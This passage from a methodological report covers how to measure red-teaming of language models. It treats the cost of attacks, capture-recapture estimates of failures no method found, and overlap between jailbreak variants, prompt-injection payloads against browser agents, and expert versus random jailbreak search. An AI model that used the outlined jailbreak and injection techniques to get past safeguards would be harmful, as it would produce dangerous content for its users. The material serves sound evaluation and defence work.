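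Token counts need to include failed runs. In *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can solve AI hacking challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used an average of 15,100 tokens in successful runs and 86,800 in failed ones. If half of its runs succeeded, there would be one failed run per success on average, so each success would take about 102,000 tokens in total. Stopping hopeless runs sooner could therefore save more tokens than shortening successful ones.

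Checking candidates by hand can cost far more than generating them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calculates the cost per validated finding by adding the costs of generating and checking candidates, then dividing by the number that prove genuine. Suppose each check takes half an hour at $100 an hour. One method spends $50 to generate 100 candidates, another spends $500 to generate 40, and each produces 20 genuine findings. The first costs about $253 per genuine finding and the second costs $125, even though the second spends ten times as much on generation. A comparison of methods should divide by the number of distinct failures left after merging duplicates.

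Wall-clock time can depend more on the tools than on the attacker. In the 400-run study, the models' computation took between 4.5% and 31.1% of a typical run's time, depending on the model, and most of the rest was spent running hacking tools. The 100 qwen runs took about 5.5 hours in total and Gemini's took about 12, but Gemini exploited all three services so much more often that it averaged about 9 minutes per complete success, compared with 13 for qwen.

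### The cost of training an attacker

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning may find failures quickly only because it has already used many queries in training. If it trained on the same target, its time-to-discovery should include those queries, and any failures it found during training should count as discovered at the point it found them.

Suppose method A needed 500 training queries on the target and found nothing during them. All its discovery times rise by 500, and f6, now at 1,300, falls outside the budget of 1,000. Method A's restricted mean rises from 491 to 791, which makes it the slowest of the three methods instead of the fastest.

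If the attacker was trained on other models, testers can average the training queries over all the targets they plan to attack. Training that uses 50,000 queries and saves 500 per failure breaks even after 100 failures, so it may be worthwhile for a company that tests many models but not for a single audit. The same applies to the past results that ProEval needs, which take little extra work if a developer already has them.

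### Automated and manual attacks

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform with hacking challenges. They counted success separately for each user on each challenge. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they automated at least some of their attempts, and 47.6% of those they worked on only by hand.

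Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The paper reports that manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of the two medians is 7.7. Manual sessions averaged 8.0 attempts, compared with 472.5 for automated sessions.

The medians exclude failed attempts, which matters more for the manual ones. Of the manual attempts, 52.4% failed, so a median that included failures would be longer than any recorded solving time. More than half of the automated attempts succeeded, so their median would still be a recorded time. Including failures could therefore reverse the order of the two medians. A Kaplan-Meier curve would not reliably fix this, because people probably tend to quit when they are making no progress.

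Users also chose their own approach. Mulla and colleagues point out that someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has little reason to write a program for it, so the manual group includes more quick solutions to easy challenges, while the automated group is left with harder challenges. The data therefore can't show how long the same people would have taken with the other approach. Assigning approaches at random would remove this bias.

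The recorded time runs from a user's first submission to the successful one, including breaks, but leaves out any time spent writing a program beforehand. Mixed approaches count as automated, so an automated time may include a long period of manual attempts. On one challenge, whatistheflag4, the median was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation, but the average was 321 hours by hand and 0.6 hours with automation. A few people who returned to the challenge weeks later could account for that reversal.

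## Estimating the failures that no method found

None of the three methods in the worked example found f10. Testers can't list the failures that every method missed, but they can estimate how many there are from how often the methods find the same failures. The larger the share of method B's failures that method A also found, the fewer failures probably remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, using a technique called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and check what share of a second catch has marks.

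### The estimate from two methods

Suppose a target has *N* failures, method A finds each with probability *p*, and method B finds each with probability *q*, independently of A. On average, A finds *Np* failures, B finds *Nq*, and both find *Npq*. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives *N*. Replacing the averages with actual counts gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of *N*, *ab* / *k*, where *a* is the number of failures A found, *b* is the number B found, and *k* is the number both found.

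*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reaches the same result by estimating how many failures both methods missed. If the methods are independent, B's ratio of hits to misses is the same for failures that A found and failures that A missed. The number both missed is therefore the number only A found times the number only B found, divided by the number both found.

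| Pair | Both found | Only the first found | Only the second found | Estimated number both missed | Lincoln-Petersen total | Chapman total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| A and C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 10.7 |
| B and C | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 20 | 14 |

The true total is ten. The estimate from A and B is 7.5, which is impossible because the three methods together found nine. The estimate assumes that A found the same share of all failures as it did of B's. A found four of B's five, so its six failures would be 80% of the total, but they are only 60%. A did better on B's failures than on the rest, since both methods missed f8, f9 and f10.

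The last column uses Chapman's correction, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*k* + 1) − 1. Unlike the original formula, it gives an estimate when the methods share no failures, and it corrects a bias in small samples. If two independent methods found six and five of ten failures, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would average 11.0 over all the possible overlaps, and Chapman's would average exactly 10. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of people inspecting software under 48 sets of conditions. Of six estimators, Chapman's was the best for deciding whether a document needed a second inspection.

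A narrow confidence interval doesn't make the estimate trustworthy. The usual 95% interval for Chapman's estimate from A and B extends only to about 8.9, so it excludes the true total. The interval accounts for random variation in which failures each method finds, but its calculation assumes that the methods are independent.

### What makes the estimate too high or too low

If the probabilities *p* and *q* differ between failures, the estimate is roughly *N* / (1 + *c*), where *c* is the covariance of *p* and *q* across failures divided by the product of their averages. When both methods tend to find the same failures, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low. When each method tends to find failures that the other misses, *c* is negative and the estimate is too high.

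As in the earlier example of easy and hard items, suppose method A finds 90% of one half of 100 failures and 10% of the other half. Method B has either the same strengths or the opposite ones:

| B's strengths | Each method finds | Both find | At least one finds | Estimated total | Estimated number remaining | Actual number remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 50 | 41 | 59 | 61 | 2 | 41 |
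| Opposite to A's | 50 | 9 | 91 | 278 | 187 | 9 |

Testers in the first case would stop far too early, and those in the second would keep searching for failures that don't exist. If they could tell the two halves apart, they could estimate each separately, at 50 failures, and get the correct total of 100 in both cases.

Estimates in red teaming are more likely to be too low, because different attacks tend to succeed on the same easy failures. Specialised methods can instead make the estimate too high. For example, a method that attacks only through web pages and one that attacks only through conversation may find almost no failures in common, even if each has found nearly every failure it can reach. In both cases, the estimate leaves out failures that no method in the comparison can reach, because they don't affect any of the counts.

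Mistakes in merging can raise or lower the estimate. If testers don't notice that A's f6 and B's f6 are the same failure, the overlap falls from four to three and the estimate rises from 7.5 to 10, which happens to be the correct total. If they wrongly merge f5, which only A found, with f7, which only B found, the overlap rises to five and the estimate falls to 6.

False positives usually inflate the total. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, compare them to the "ghost" animals that biologists record when they misread a genetic sample. A ghost adds to the count of marked animals, but nobody recaptures it. In the earlier example, where two methods each find 20 real failures and share 15, the estimate is 26.7. If the judge adds five false failures to each list, and the lists share none of them, the estimate rises to 41.7.

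Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect on a huge computer-checked proof, where they could count exactly how often one file uses something from another. They combined this complete list with the results of a text search, about 82% of which were correct, and got an estimate 1.22 times the true number. When one list is complete and correct, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate equals the true number divided by the other list's precision, the share of its entries that are correct.

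Repairs to the target between the two runs also make the estimate too high, because B can't rediscover failures that the developer has fixed.

Data on rediscovery in real software are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) each year. If outsiders and the holders searched independently, outsiders would be finding about 5.7% of all such flaws a year, which would leave a very large number unfound. But people who keep flaws private may prefer ones that others are unlikely to find, and that would make the number of remaining flaws look larger than it is. Researchers also disagree about whether finding flaws noticeably reduces the number left to find. One study found no clear depletion in mature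 software, while another found that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD declined after years of audits.

### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1970s. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), Mills proposed in 1972 that engineers plant artificial defects in a program. If testers find half of the planted defects, they have presumably found about half of the real ones. Critics replied that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimated total too low. In 1973, Basin replaced the planted defects with those found by a second tester.

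Eick and colleagues brought the technique to software inspections, in which several people read a document separately and list its defects. In 1992, they reported on 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors, who thought the estimates were plausible.

Briand and colleagues had a stricter test, because they knew of 15 to 29 defects in each document. They combined the defect lists of individual software professionals at NASA into every possible team of a given size. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard of a median error within 20% and no extreme estimates. One estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number. A red-teaming comparison with two or three methods is in the range where these estimators did worst.

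For larger teams, they recommended the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of failures found so far plus (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number found by only one of the *k* inspectors. In the worked example, four of the nine failures were found by only one of the three methods, so the estimate is 9 + 4 × 2/3, or about 11.7. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field still lacked experience using it in practice.

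Grouping defects by difficulty works less well when researchers don't know the groups in advance. Briand and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked for language errors in a text. The researchers estimated the number of errors separately for those found by more than 40% of the readers and for the rest. This improved the estimate but left it too low. When they separated errors found by exactly one reader from the others, the estimate was too high.

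Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, tried to avoid extreme errors by adding a second technique to capture-recapture. This technique sorts the defects by how many inspectors found each one, fits a decreasing curve to those counts, and estimates the total number of defects as the point where the curve drops below half an inspector. Their procedure chooses between the two techniques based on the data. The procedure was about as accurate as either technique alone and produced no extreme estimates on their data.

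### Log-linear models for three or more methods

Testers who use three methods can measure some of the dependence between them, whereas testers with only two have to assume independence. A log-linear model writes the logarithm of the expected number of failures found by each combination of methods as the sum of a constant, a term for each method, and an interaction term for each pair. The interaction term is positive if the two methods share more failures than they would by chance.

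With three methods, failures fall into eight groups according to which methods found them, and testers can count every group except the failures that all three missed. A complete model has eight terms, including a three-way interaction, which is too many to estimate from seven counts, so testers usually set the three-way term to zero. This assumes that the link between A and B, measured by the odds ratio, is equally strong among failures that C found and failures that C missed. Testers can't check this assumption without knowing how many failures all three methods missed, which is the number they are trying to estimate. Adding a fourth method lets them estimate the three-way terms, but they can't estimate the four-way term for the same reason.

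With all the pairwise terms included, the estimated number of missed failures is

With three red-teaming methods, A, B and C, the number of failures that no method found can be estimated as (all three × only A × only B × only C) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C), where each term is the number of failures found by exactly those methods.

In the worked example, the numerator is 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 and the denominator is 3 × 1 × 0, so the formula gives no estimate because it divides by zero. Small tests often have empty combinations, and testers then need a simpler model. They can keep only the interaction between A and B, which have the largest overlap. This amounts to treating A and B as a single method. Together A and B found seven failures, and C found four, including two of those seven. The estimated total is 7 × 4 / 2, or 14, which is too high but possible.

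### Six conditions from a study of agent logs

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how many actions by AI agents are missing from every log. Actions correspond to failures here, and logs to methods. The main experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while interrupting the delivery of two activity logs for 15 to 45 seconds. A third source, the final state of the environment, showed what the agents had changed but not what they had later undone or overwritten. A separate ledger held the true count.

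The estimator pooled the two activity logs and compared them with the final state, much as the last example pooled A and B and compared them with C. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and its median error was about 4 actions in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Counting every action that appeared in at least one source gave a median error of 22. Theodoro excluded 23 other runs for technical faults, many of which occurred when the laptop running the experiment went to sleep or ran low on battery. If those runs count as misses, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%.

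The interval estimated from the two activity logs alone contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. The same interruptions had removed records from both logs, so the overlap between the logs gave little information about the records missing from both. Two attack methods that use the same attacking model could have a similar problem.

Theodoro also simulated cases in which the estimate fails without any warning. In one, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final state couldn't show. The share of intervals that contained the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, although the intervals were barely wider than before. The study concludes that six conditions have to hold:

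1. No trusted counter numbers every action, since otherwise nobody needs an estimate.
2. Auditors can match records of the same action exactly.
3. At least two logs record every kind of action individually, and neither loses a whole batch at once.
4. One source is of a different kind from the others.
5. Actions that the logs lose together are as visible to that source as all other actions.
6. The interval allows for losses that come in blocks.

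Auditors have to check these conditions by examining how the logs work, because they can't tell from the estimate when one fails. In red teaming, the second condition means merging findings correctly. For the fourth, human testers could be the different source, alongside several automated methods. The fifth would then require that failures missed by all the automated methods be no harder for people to find than the rest, which is difficult to guarantee.

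Theodoro describes two other applications from 2026. VSAT, by Daishiro Hirashima, estimates how completely a language model has audited the security of a web application. It treats each of several audit perspectives as a separate capture. A project by Parit Kansal used language models as judges to estimate the number of labelling errors in a dataset. Its intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a raw count of the errors found.

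### Estimates from a single method

Testers with only one method can use how often it finds each failure to estimate how many it has missed. A method that keeps finding the same few failures has probably found most of those it can find, but if it has found many failures only once, it can probably find more. Ecologists call species seen exactly once singletons and those seen exactly twice doubletons.

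The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next query reveals a new failure is *s* / *n*, where *s* is the number of singletons (failures hit exactly once) and *n* is the number of queries so far. The probability that *n* queries miss a failure with hit rate *p* and the next query hits it is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that the failure is a singleton after *n* + 1 queries is (*n* + 1) times as large, because any of the *n* + 1 queries could be the one that hits it. Dividing the expected number of singletons by the number of queries therefore gives the chance of finding a new failure.

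Chao's estimator uses the number of singletons (failures hit once), *s*, and doubletons (failures hit twice), *d*, to estimate how many failures remain. The estimate is *s*² / (2*d*), or *s*(*s* − 1) / 2 if there are no doubletons. If every failure has the same small hit rate and produces λ hits on average, the expected shares with zero, one and two hits are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first, so the formula is right on average in large samples. If hit rates vary, the true number is higher, so statisticians treat the estimate as a lower bound.

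Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, combines these estimates to predict what more testing would find. Suppose a method has found 12 failures in 1,000 queries, six of them once and three of them twice:

- The chance that the next query reveals a new failure is 6/1,000, or 0.6%.
- At least 6² / (2 × 3), or six, failures remain, for a total of 18.
- Another 1,000 queries should reveal about 3.8 of them and reduce the chance of something new on the following query to about 0.2%.

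Good-Turing can also help when a test finds no failures. Testers can sort all the target's responses, including harmless ones, into types. If 20 types have appeared exactly once in 1,000 queries, the chance that the next query reveals a new type is about 2%. A first failure would be a new type, so the chance that the next query produces one is at most about 2%. Like any estimate here, this one applies only to the method that wrote the queries and to failures that the judge can recognise.

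### When the search adapts

Like the discovery curve, these formulas assume a search that doesn't adapt. In the STADS study, Böhme tested how much this matters by running the adaptive fuzzer AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as AFL generated more inputs.

Red-teaming methods can adapt much more strongly. A search that creates variations on each success soon turns its singletons into failures with many hits, so few failures appear to remain. A search that avoids repeating itself has the opposite effect. If it finds 12 failures once each, all 12 are singletons, and the formula adds 12 × 11 / 2, or 66, failures that may not exist. Methods that stop working on a request after the first success inflate the estimate in the same way.

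One solution is to count complete, independent runs instead of queries. A singleton is then a failure that appeared in only one run, and with *k* runs Chao's formula becomes (*k* − 1)/*k* × *s*² / 2*d*. In the Snyk experiment, 80 findings outside the reference list appeared in one of five repeats and 59 in two to four. Even if all 59 appeared in exactly two, the formula gives about 43 further findings that more repeats could produce (0.8 × 80² / (2 × 59)). Some of these would be false alarms.

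### Failures that both methods could find

Overlap counts leave out the failures that two methods would share only with a larger budget. The statistician Anne Chao and colleagues developed an estimator of the number of species shared by two places, which testers can use to correct for this. It adds three terms to the number of shared failures observed so far:

- *s*₁² / 2*d*₁ estimates the failures that B has found and A could find. Here *s*₁ and *d*₁ are the numbers of shared failures that A has hit once and twice.
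- *s*₂² / 2*d*₂ does the same for failures that A has found and B could find, using B's hits.
- *s*₁₂² / 4*d*₁₂ estimates the failures that both could find but neither has. Here *s*₁₂ is the number that both have hit exactly once, and *d*₁₂ the number that both have hit exactly twice.

Suppose A and B share eight failures, and A has found 12 others that B hasn't, while B has found seven that A hasn't. Of the shared failures, A has hit four once and two twice, and B has hit two once and one twice. Two were hit once by each method, and one was hit twice by each. The three terms are then 4, 2 and 1, so the methods should eventually share at least 15 failures. About four of B's seven exclusive failures, and two of A's 12, are exclusive only because the search ended too soon. Counting these six as shared would raise the Jaccard index from 8/27, or 0.30, to 14/27, or 0.52. With so few failures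 hit twice, however, small changes in the counts can change the estimate substantially. If B had hit two of the shared failures twice instead of one, the second term would fall by half.

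## Measured overlap between attacks on language models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 publish which test items each attack broke. ProbeLLM's Venn diagrams and AutoPI's counts of techniques, described earlier, are among the exceptions. Large comparisons usually report only success rates. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate for each of 30 attacks on each of ten models, all scored by one judge. The overlaps could be calculated from the record its software saves of every attempt, but the rates alone only set limits on them.

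When two attacks both have high success rates, those rates put tight limits on their overlap. On GPT-5.1, two versions of an attack called JAIL-CON succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests, so both must have succeeded on at least 84%. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the 30 attacks never succeeded, but Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests and RTS-Attack on 51%. The overlap between those two could be anywhere from 33% to 51% of requests, so RTS-Attack may have succeeded on every request that Mousetrap missed, or on none of them.

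*MetaCipher* (2025) compares ciphers that disguise harmful requests. It measures the overlap between two ciphers directly, by calculating the Jaccard index of the sets of requests on which each cipher succeeded against the same model. These ciphers are all variants of one attack, and the most detailed study of this kind also compares different settings of a single attack.

### Variants of a single attack

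In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) examined how much an attack's results depend on its settings. They used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and judged the responses with HarmBench's own classifier.

The researchers used two attacks. The first, PAIR, comes with three templates that instruct the attacking model to use role play, logical arguments or appeals to authority. They ran each template for one, two and three rounds, which makes nine settings. The second, bijection learning, teaches the target model a made-up alphabet through examples and then writes the request in it. Combining six degrees of scrambling with six numbers of examples makes 36 settings.

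Maple and colleagues propose two measures to report alongside the best success rate:

- Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one setting broke.
- The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the best setting's success rate minus the average over all settings, divided by the best rate. It is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if one works and the others mostly fail.

| Attack | Target | Best setting | Average setting | VSM | Union Coverage |
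|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The union exceeds the best setting by 18 to 33 percentage points. All three targets are small or older open-weight models. Maple and colleagues left out closed frontier models because running every setting on them would have cost too much.

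The VSM depends heavily on which settings are averaged. PAIR's values partly reflect the number of rounds, since a one-round search has a smaller budget than a three-round search. If only the three-round settings are included, the VSM falls to 0.14 on Mistral and 0.11 on Qwen. Most of the variation measured for PAIR therefore came from the budget, not the choice of template.

### Comparing the unions with chance

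Maple and colleagues call the templates complementary because different templates break different requests, but any three imperfect attacks would do that to some extent by chance. On Mistral with three rounds, if the templates failed independently, all three would miss a request with probability 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or about 7%, so together they would break about 93% of requests.

| Target | Rounds | Role play | Logical appeal | Authority | Union if independent | Observed union |
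|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 19% | 17% | 24% | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 42% | 31% | 47% | 79% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 53% | 55% | 69% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 28% | 31% | 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 53% | 56% | 61% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 61% | 64% | 75% | 96% | 93% |

The observed union is never larger than expected by chance, and in most rows it is a few points smaller. This doesn't prove that the templates are interchangeable, because requests that are easy for all three could hide a real difference between them.

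The study has no repeat-run control, so the observed union of 88% on Mistral could be higher or lower than three runs of the best template, authority, would achieve. Those runs would have a union of 69% if the template succeeded on the same requests every time, and 97% if it had an independent 69% chance of succeeding on each request in each run.

The three-template union also uses three times as many queries as one template. Three templates run for one round each send as many prompts as one template run for three rounds, so the published rates allow one comparison at equal numbers of queries. On Mistral, the three templates together succeeded on 48% of requests after one round, while each template alone succeeded on at least 53% after three. On Qwen, the three together succeeded on 66% after one round, which is more than role play (61%) or logical appeals (64%) achieved alone after three,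 but less than authority (75%). Later rounds have an advantage because PAIR can use the target's earlier replies.

For bijection learning, the settings overlap much more than independent ones would. Multiplying the failure rates of all 36 settings predicts a union of 96% on Qwen and 64% on Llama, compared with the observed 85% and 43%. (On Mistral, both figures are about 100%.)

The bijection experiment also contains something close to a repeat-run control. Six of the 36 settings leave all 26 letters unchanged, so they don't disguise the request at all and differ only in the number of examples. These six near-repeats account for much of the gap between the best setting and the union:

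| Target | Best setting | Union of the six undisguised settings | Union of all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 31% | 43% |

These near-repeats accounted for 31 of the 33 extra points on Qwen but only 14 of the 26 on Llama, so the disguised versions may have contributed more on Llama.

Repeating a harmful request can produce a harmful answer even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. Their rubric-based judge rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests, although it had rated none harmful in the ordinary baseline test. The best of their eight attacks reached only 30% on the same model with the same judge. Some answers to the repeated requests were incoherent or irrelevant, so judging errors may explain part of the 50%. The combined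 successes from dozens of attack settings should still be compared with the results of dozens of plain repeats.

### The case for reporting the union anyway

Maple and colleagues argue that a defender needs to know every request on which some version of an attack can succeed, because patching against the best-known setting may leave the others effective. This argument holds even if the settings aren't complementary, since a user who gets a harmful answer on the third try through luck still has that answer.

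Maple and colleagues also consider the objection that papers should report the best success rate because it represents what an attacker can achieve. They agree that it correctly describes the strongest single setting, but an attacker can try several. Another objection is that many papers already publish results for different settings. Those results are usually separate success rates, so readers can't work out the union from them. Maple and colleagues add that researchers often run many settings anyway to choose the best one, so reporting the rest takes little extra work.

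Taking the VSM into account can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack has a best rate of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and another has a best rate of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. Their average rates are 16% and 40%, so the second is the better choice for someone who can't tune the settings.

Union Coverage can rise but not fall as researchers add settings, so PAIR's 88% from nine settings and bijection learning's 100% from 36 don't show which attack has the wider reach.

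It also doesn't show how many requests were broken by only one setting. On Mistral with three rounds, the templates had 177 successes across 88 requests. Those totals are possible if no request was broken by exactly one template, and also if 43 were. Publishing the result for each request under each setting would give the number.

### Two false claims on a web page

The clearest evidence that two attacks find different failures comes from *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of browser agents. The study tested four fast decision models, which choose an action without writing out any reasoning. In each of 1,440 artificial tasks, the model had to click the correct answer to a small calculation using numbers on a web page.

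The attacker controlled one comment on the page and used it to deliver one of two payloads. A conclusion payload states a false answer, for example that A is greater than B. An evidence payload gives the data a false meaning, for example that A stands for a negative number. The researchers ran every task on a clean page and on the page with each payload.

One of the models, Jev 1.13, answered 1,365 tasks correctly on the clean page, but only 183 of these (13.41%) stayed correct under both payloads. The conclusion payload caused 838 failures and the evidence payload caused 867. These counts imply that 523 failures were shared, 315 were exclusive to the conclusion payload, and 344 were exclusive to the evidence payload, for a Jaccard index of 0.44. All four models had failures exclusive to each payload.

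This overlap is also close to what independence would predict, 532 shared failures, but that prediction pools six types of task. Both payloads succeed often on some types and rarely on others, and mixing the types inflates the overlap, as in the earlier example of easy and hard items. The expected union can be calculated separately for each type from the published rates. Here, a success means that Jev 1.13 clicked the wrong answer that the attacker wanted, and each type has 240 tasks.

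| Task type | Conclusion payload | Evidence payload | Union if independent | Observed union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 55.0% | 89.6% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| Sum | 55.8% | 71.7% | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| Difference | 93.3% | 85.8% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Expression | 45.4% | 47.9% | 71.6% | 79.2% |
| Product | 82.9% | 57.9% | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| Percentage | 42.5% | 11.2% | 48.9% | 48.8% |

The union is larger than chance predicts in five of the six types. For sums, the excess is about 16 tasks, more than four times the standard deviation that chance would produce. The union is also larger than expected in five of six types for Jev 1.14 and Microsoft Decision-1, but in only two for OpenAI's Luna Decisions. Whether two attacks complement each other can therefore depend on the target.

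Task difficulty probably explains the pattern. Li and colleagues found that conclusion payloads worked better on hard tasks and evidence payloads on easy ones. They suggest that a model accepts a ready-made answer when it can't do the calculation in one step. When the calculation is easy, the model does it correctly but from the false premise. With Jev 1.13, the share of tasks that ended in a confident error rose from 26% at the easiest level to 65% at the hardest under the conclusion payload, and fell from 66% to 11% under the evidence payload.

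The researchers would also have misjudged a defence if they had tested it with only one payload. When they told Jev 1.13 to weigh outside claims cautiously against the original records, the conclusion payload's success rate fell from 62% to 44%, but the evidence payload's rose from 61% to 67%.

These overlaps may not hold for models that reason before acting. GPT-6 Luna, which shares its base model with Luna Decisions, answered 96% of poisoned pages correctly in a smaller test with the cautious instruction and a short reasoning step. So few failures would leave little overlap to measure.

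### Expert guidance and random search

The most relevant evidence for frontier models comes from the AI Security Leaderboard, where Timm and colleagues compared random search with one experienced red-teamer in July 2026. Both built attacks by combining techniques from the same set of 67. The random search produced 1,000 combinations, and the red-teamer specified 500. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

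| Target | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert was far more productive, and the expert's jailbreaks more often worked in several domains. But the expert and random search mostly did best in the same domains. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model. Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance improves attacks on weak points that random search already exposes but doesn't uncover different kinds of vulnerability.

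The data support a narrower conclusion because they compare success rates by domain, not individual failures. The two searches could have matching success rates in a domain but succeed on different requests.

The correlation also combines differences between domains with differences between models. If Grok had a higher success rate than Gemini in every domain under both searches, but the order of the domains within each model was random, the rank correlation would still average about 0.76. Separate correlations for each model would be more informative, although each would use only five domains.

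The result is further limited because the expert and the random search used the same list of techniques. The expert could choose better combinations but couldn't add techniques to the list. The experiment therefore shows the value of experience in choosing among known techniques, but not what an expert who could also invent new ones would find.

### Human and automated testers

There is little direct evidence on how much the failures found by human and automated testers overlap. No published comparison appears to give both the same budget on a current frontier model and report which failures each found.

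*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) comes close to measuring this overlap. It tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with automated attacks and a human red-teaming competition. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants therefore broke everything that the search broke, as well as the 31% of cases where it failed.

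This comparison favours the humans because it sets the pooled successes of many people against a single search. It also counts cases rather than weaknesses, so the search may have broken some cases in a way that no person tried. Human attacks remain a valuable complement to automated ones "at least for now", according to the October 2025 paper.

The Crucible hacking challenges point to a small contribution from each side. In the results that Mulla and colleagues published for 30 challenges, users solved 27 both by hand and with automation, two only with automation, and one only by hand. That gives a Jaccard index of 0.90, but the three exclusive results vary greatly in strength:

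- Only about two users tried automation on squeeze3, the challenge that people solved only by hand. Since just 9% of manual users solved it, two failures say almost nothing about automation.
- Only about four users worked on popcorn entirely by hand, and none of them succeeded according to the table of results. Elsewhere, the paper gives a manual solving time for the same challenge, which would make it a shared success.
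- On deeptweak, none of about 17 manual users succeeded, compared with nine of about 16 who used automation. This gap is too large to put down to luck, but it may reflect who chose to automate.

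## Measured overlap between tools that find software vulnerabilities

Overlap is easier to measure between tools that find software vulnerabilities than between attacks on language models. Testers can often confirm a vulnerability by running the program, for example with an input that makes it crash. Two tools that point to the same faulty line have usually found the same vulnerability. Researchers can also plant vulnerabilities in a program and check which ones each tool finds.

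Some earlier comparisons covered only static analysers, which examine a program's code without running it. In 2022, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner tested several on 192 real vulnerabilities in 27 projects written in C. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that single analysers missed 47% to 80% of these vulnerabilities, and combinations missed 30% to 69%. The combinations also flagged 15 percentage points more of the functions, which left more for people to check.

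### A static analyser and six AI configurations

Tal and colleagues created Snyk VulnBench 2.0, a set of 108 known vulnerabilities in 20 open-source web applications. They all work for Snyk, which makes Snyk Code, the static analyser they tested. They compared it with three configurations of Claude Code's security review and three of OpenAI's Codex Security, none of which saw the list. (They scored a third AI scanner, DeepSec, by a different rule and kept it out of the comparison.)

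A tool had to name the right type of vulnerability. For 90 of the 108, it also had to locate both the source, where the attacker's input enters the program, and the sink, the dangerous operation that the input reaches. Each location had to be within two lines of the one on the list.

All seven configurations together found 101 vulnerabilities. Snyk Code by itself found 89, as many as the best pair of AI configurations found together. Snyk Code and Claude Code with Opus 5 at its "xhigh" effort setting together found all 101.

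The published counts also give the overlap for several pairs of tools. The last column is the overlap expected if the two tools were independent, calculated from each tool's total.

| Pair | Both found | Only the first | Only the second | Jaccard index | Expected shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code and Opus 5 (xhigh effort) | 73 | 16 | 12 | 0.72 | 70 |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (both xhigh effort) | 71 | 14 | 2 | 0.82 | 57 |
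| Opus 5 at xhigh effort and at medium effort with access to Snyk Code | 80 | 5 | 0 | 0.94 | 63 |

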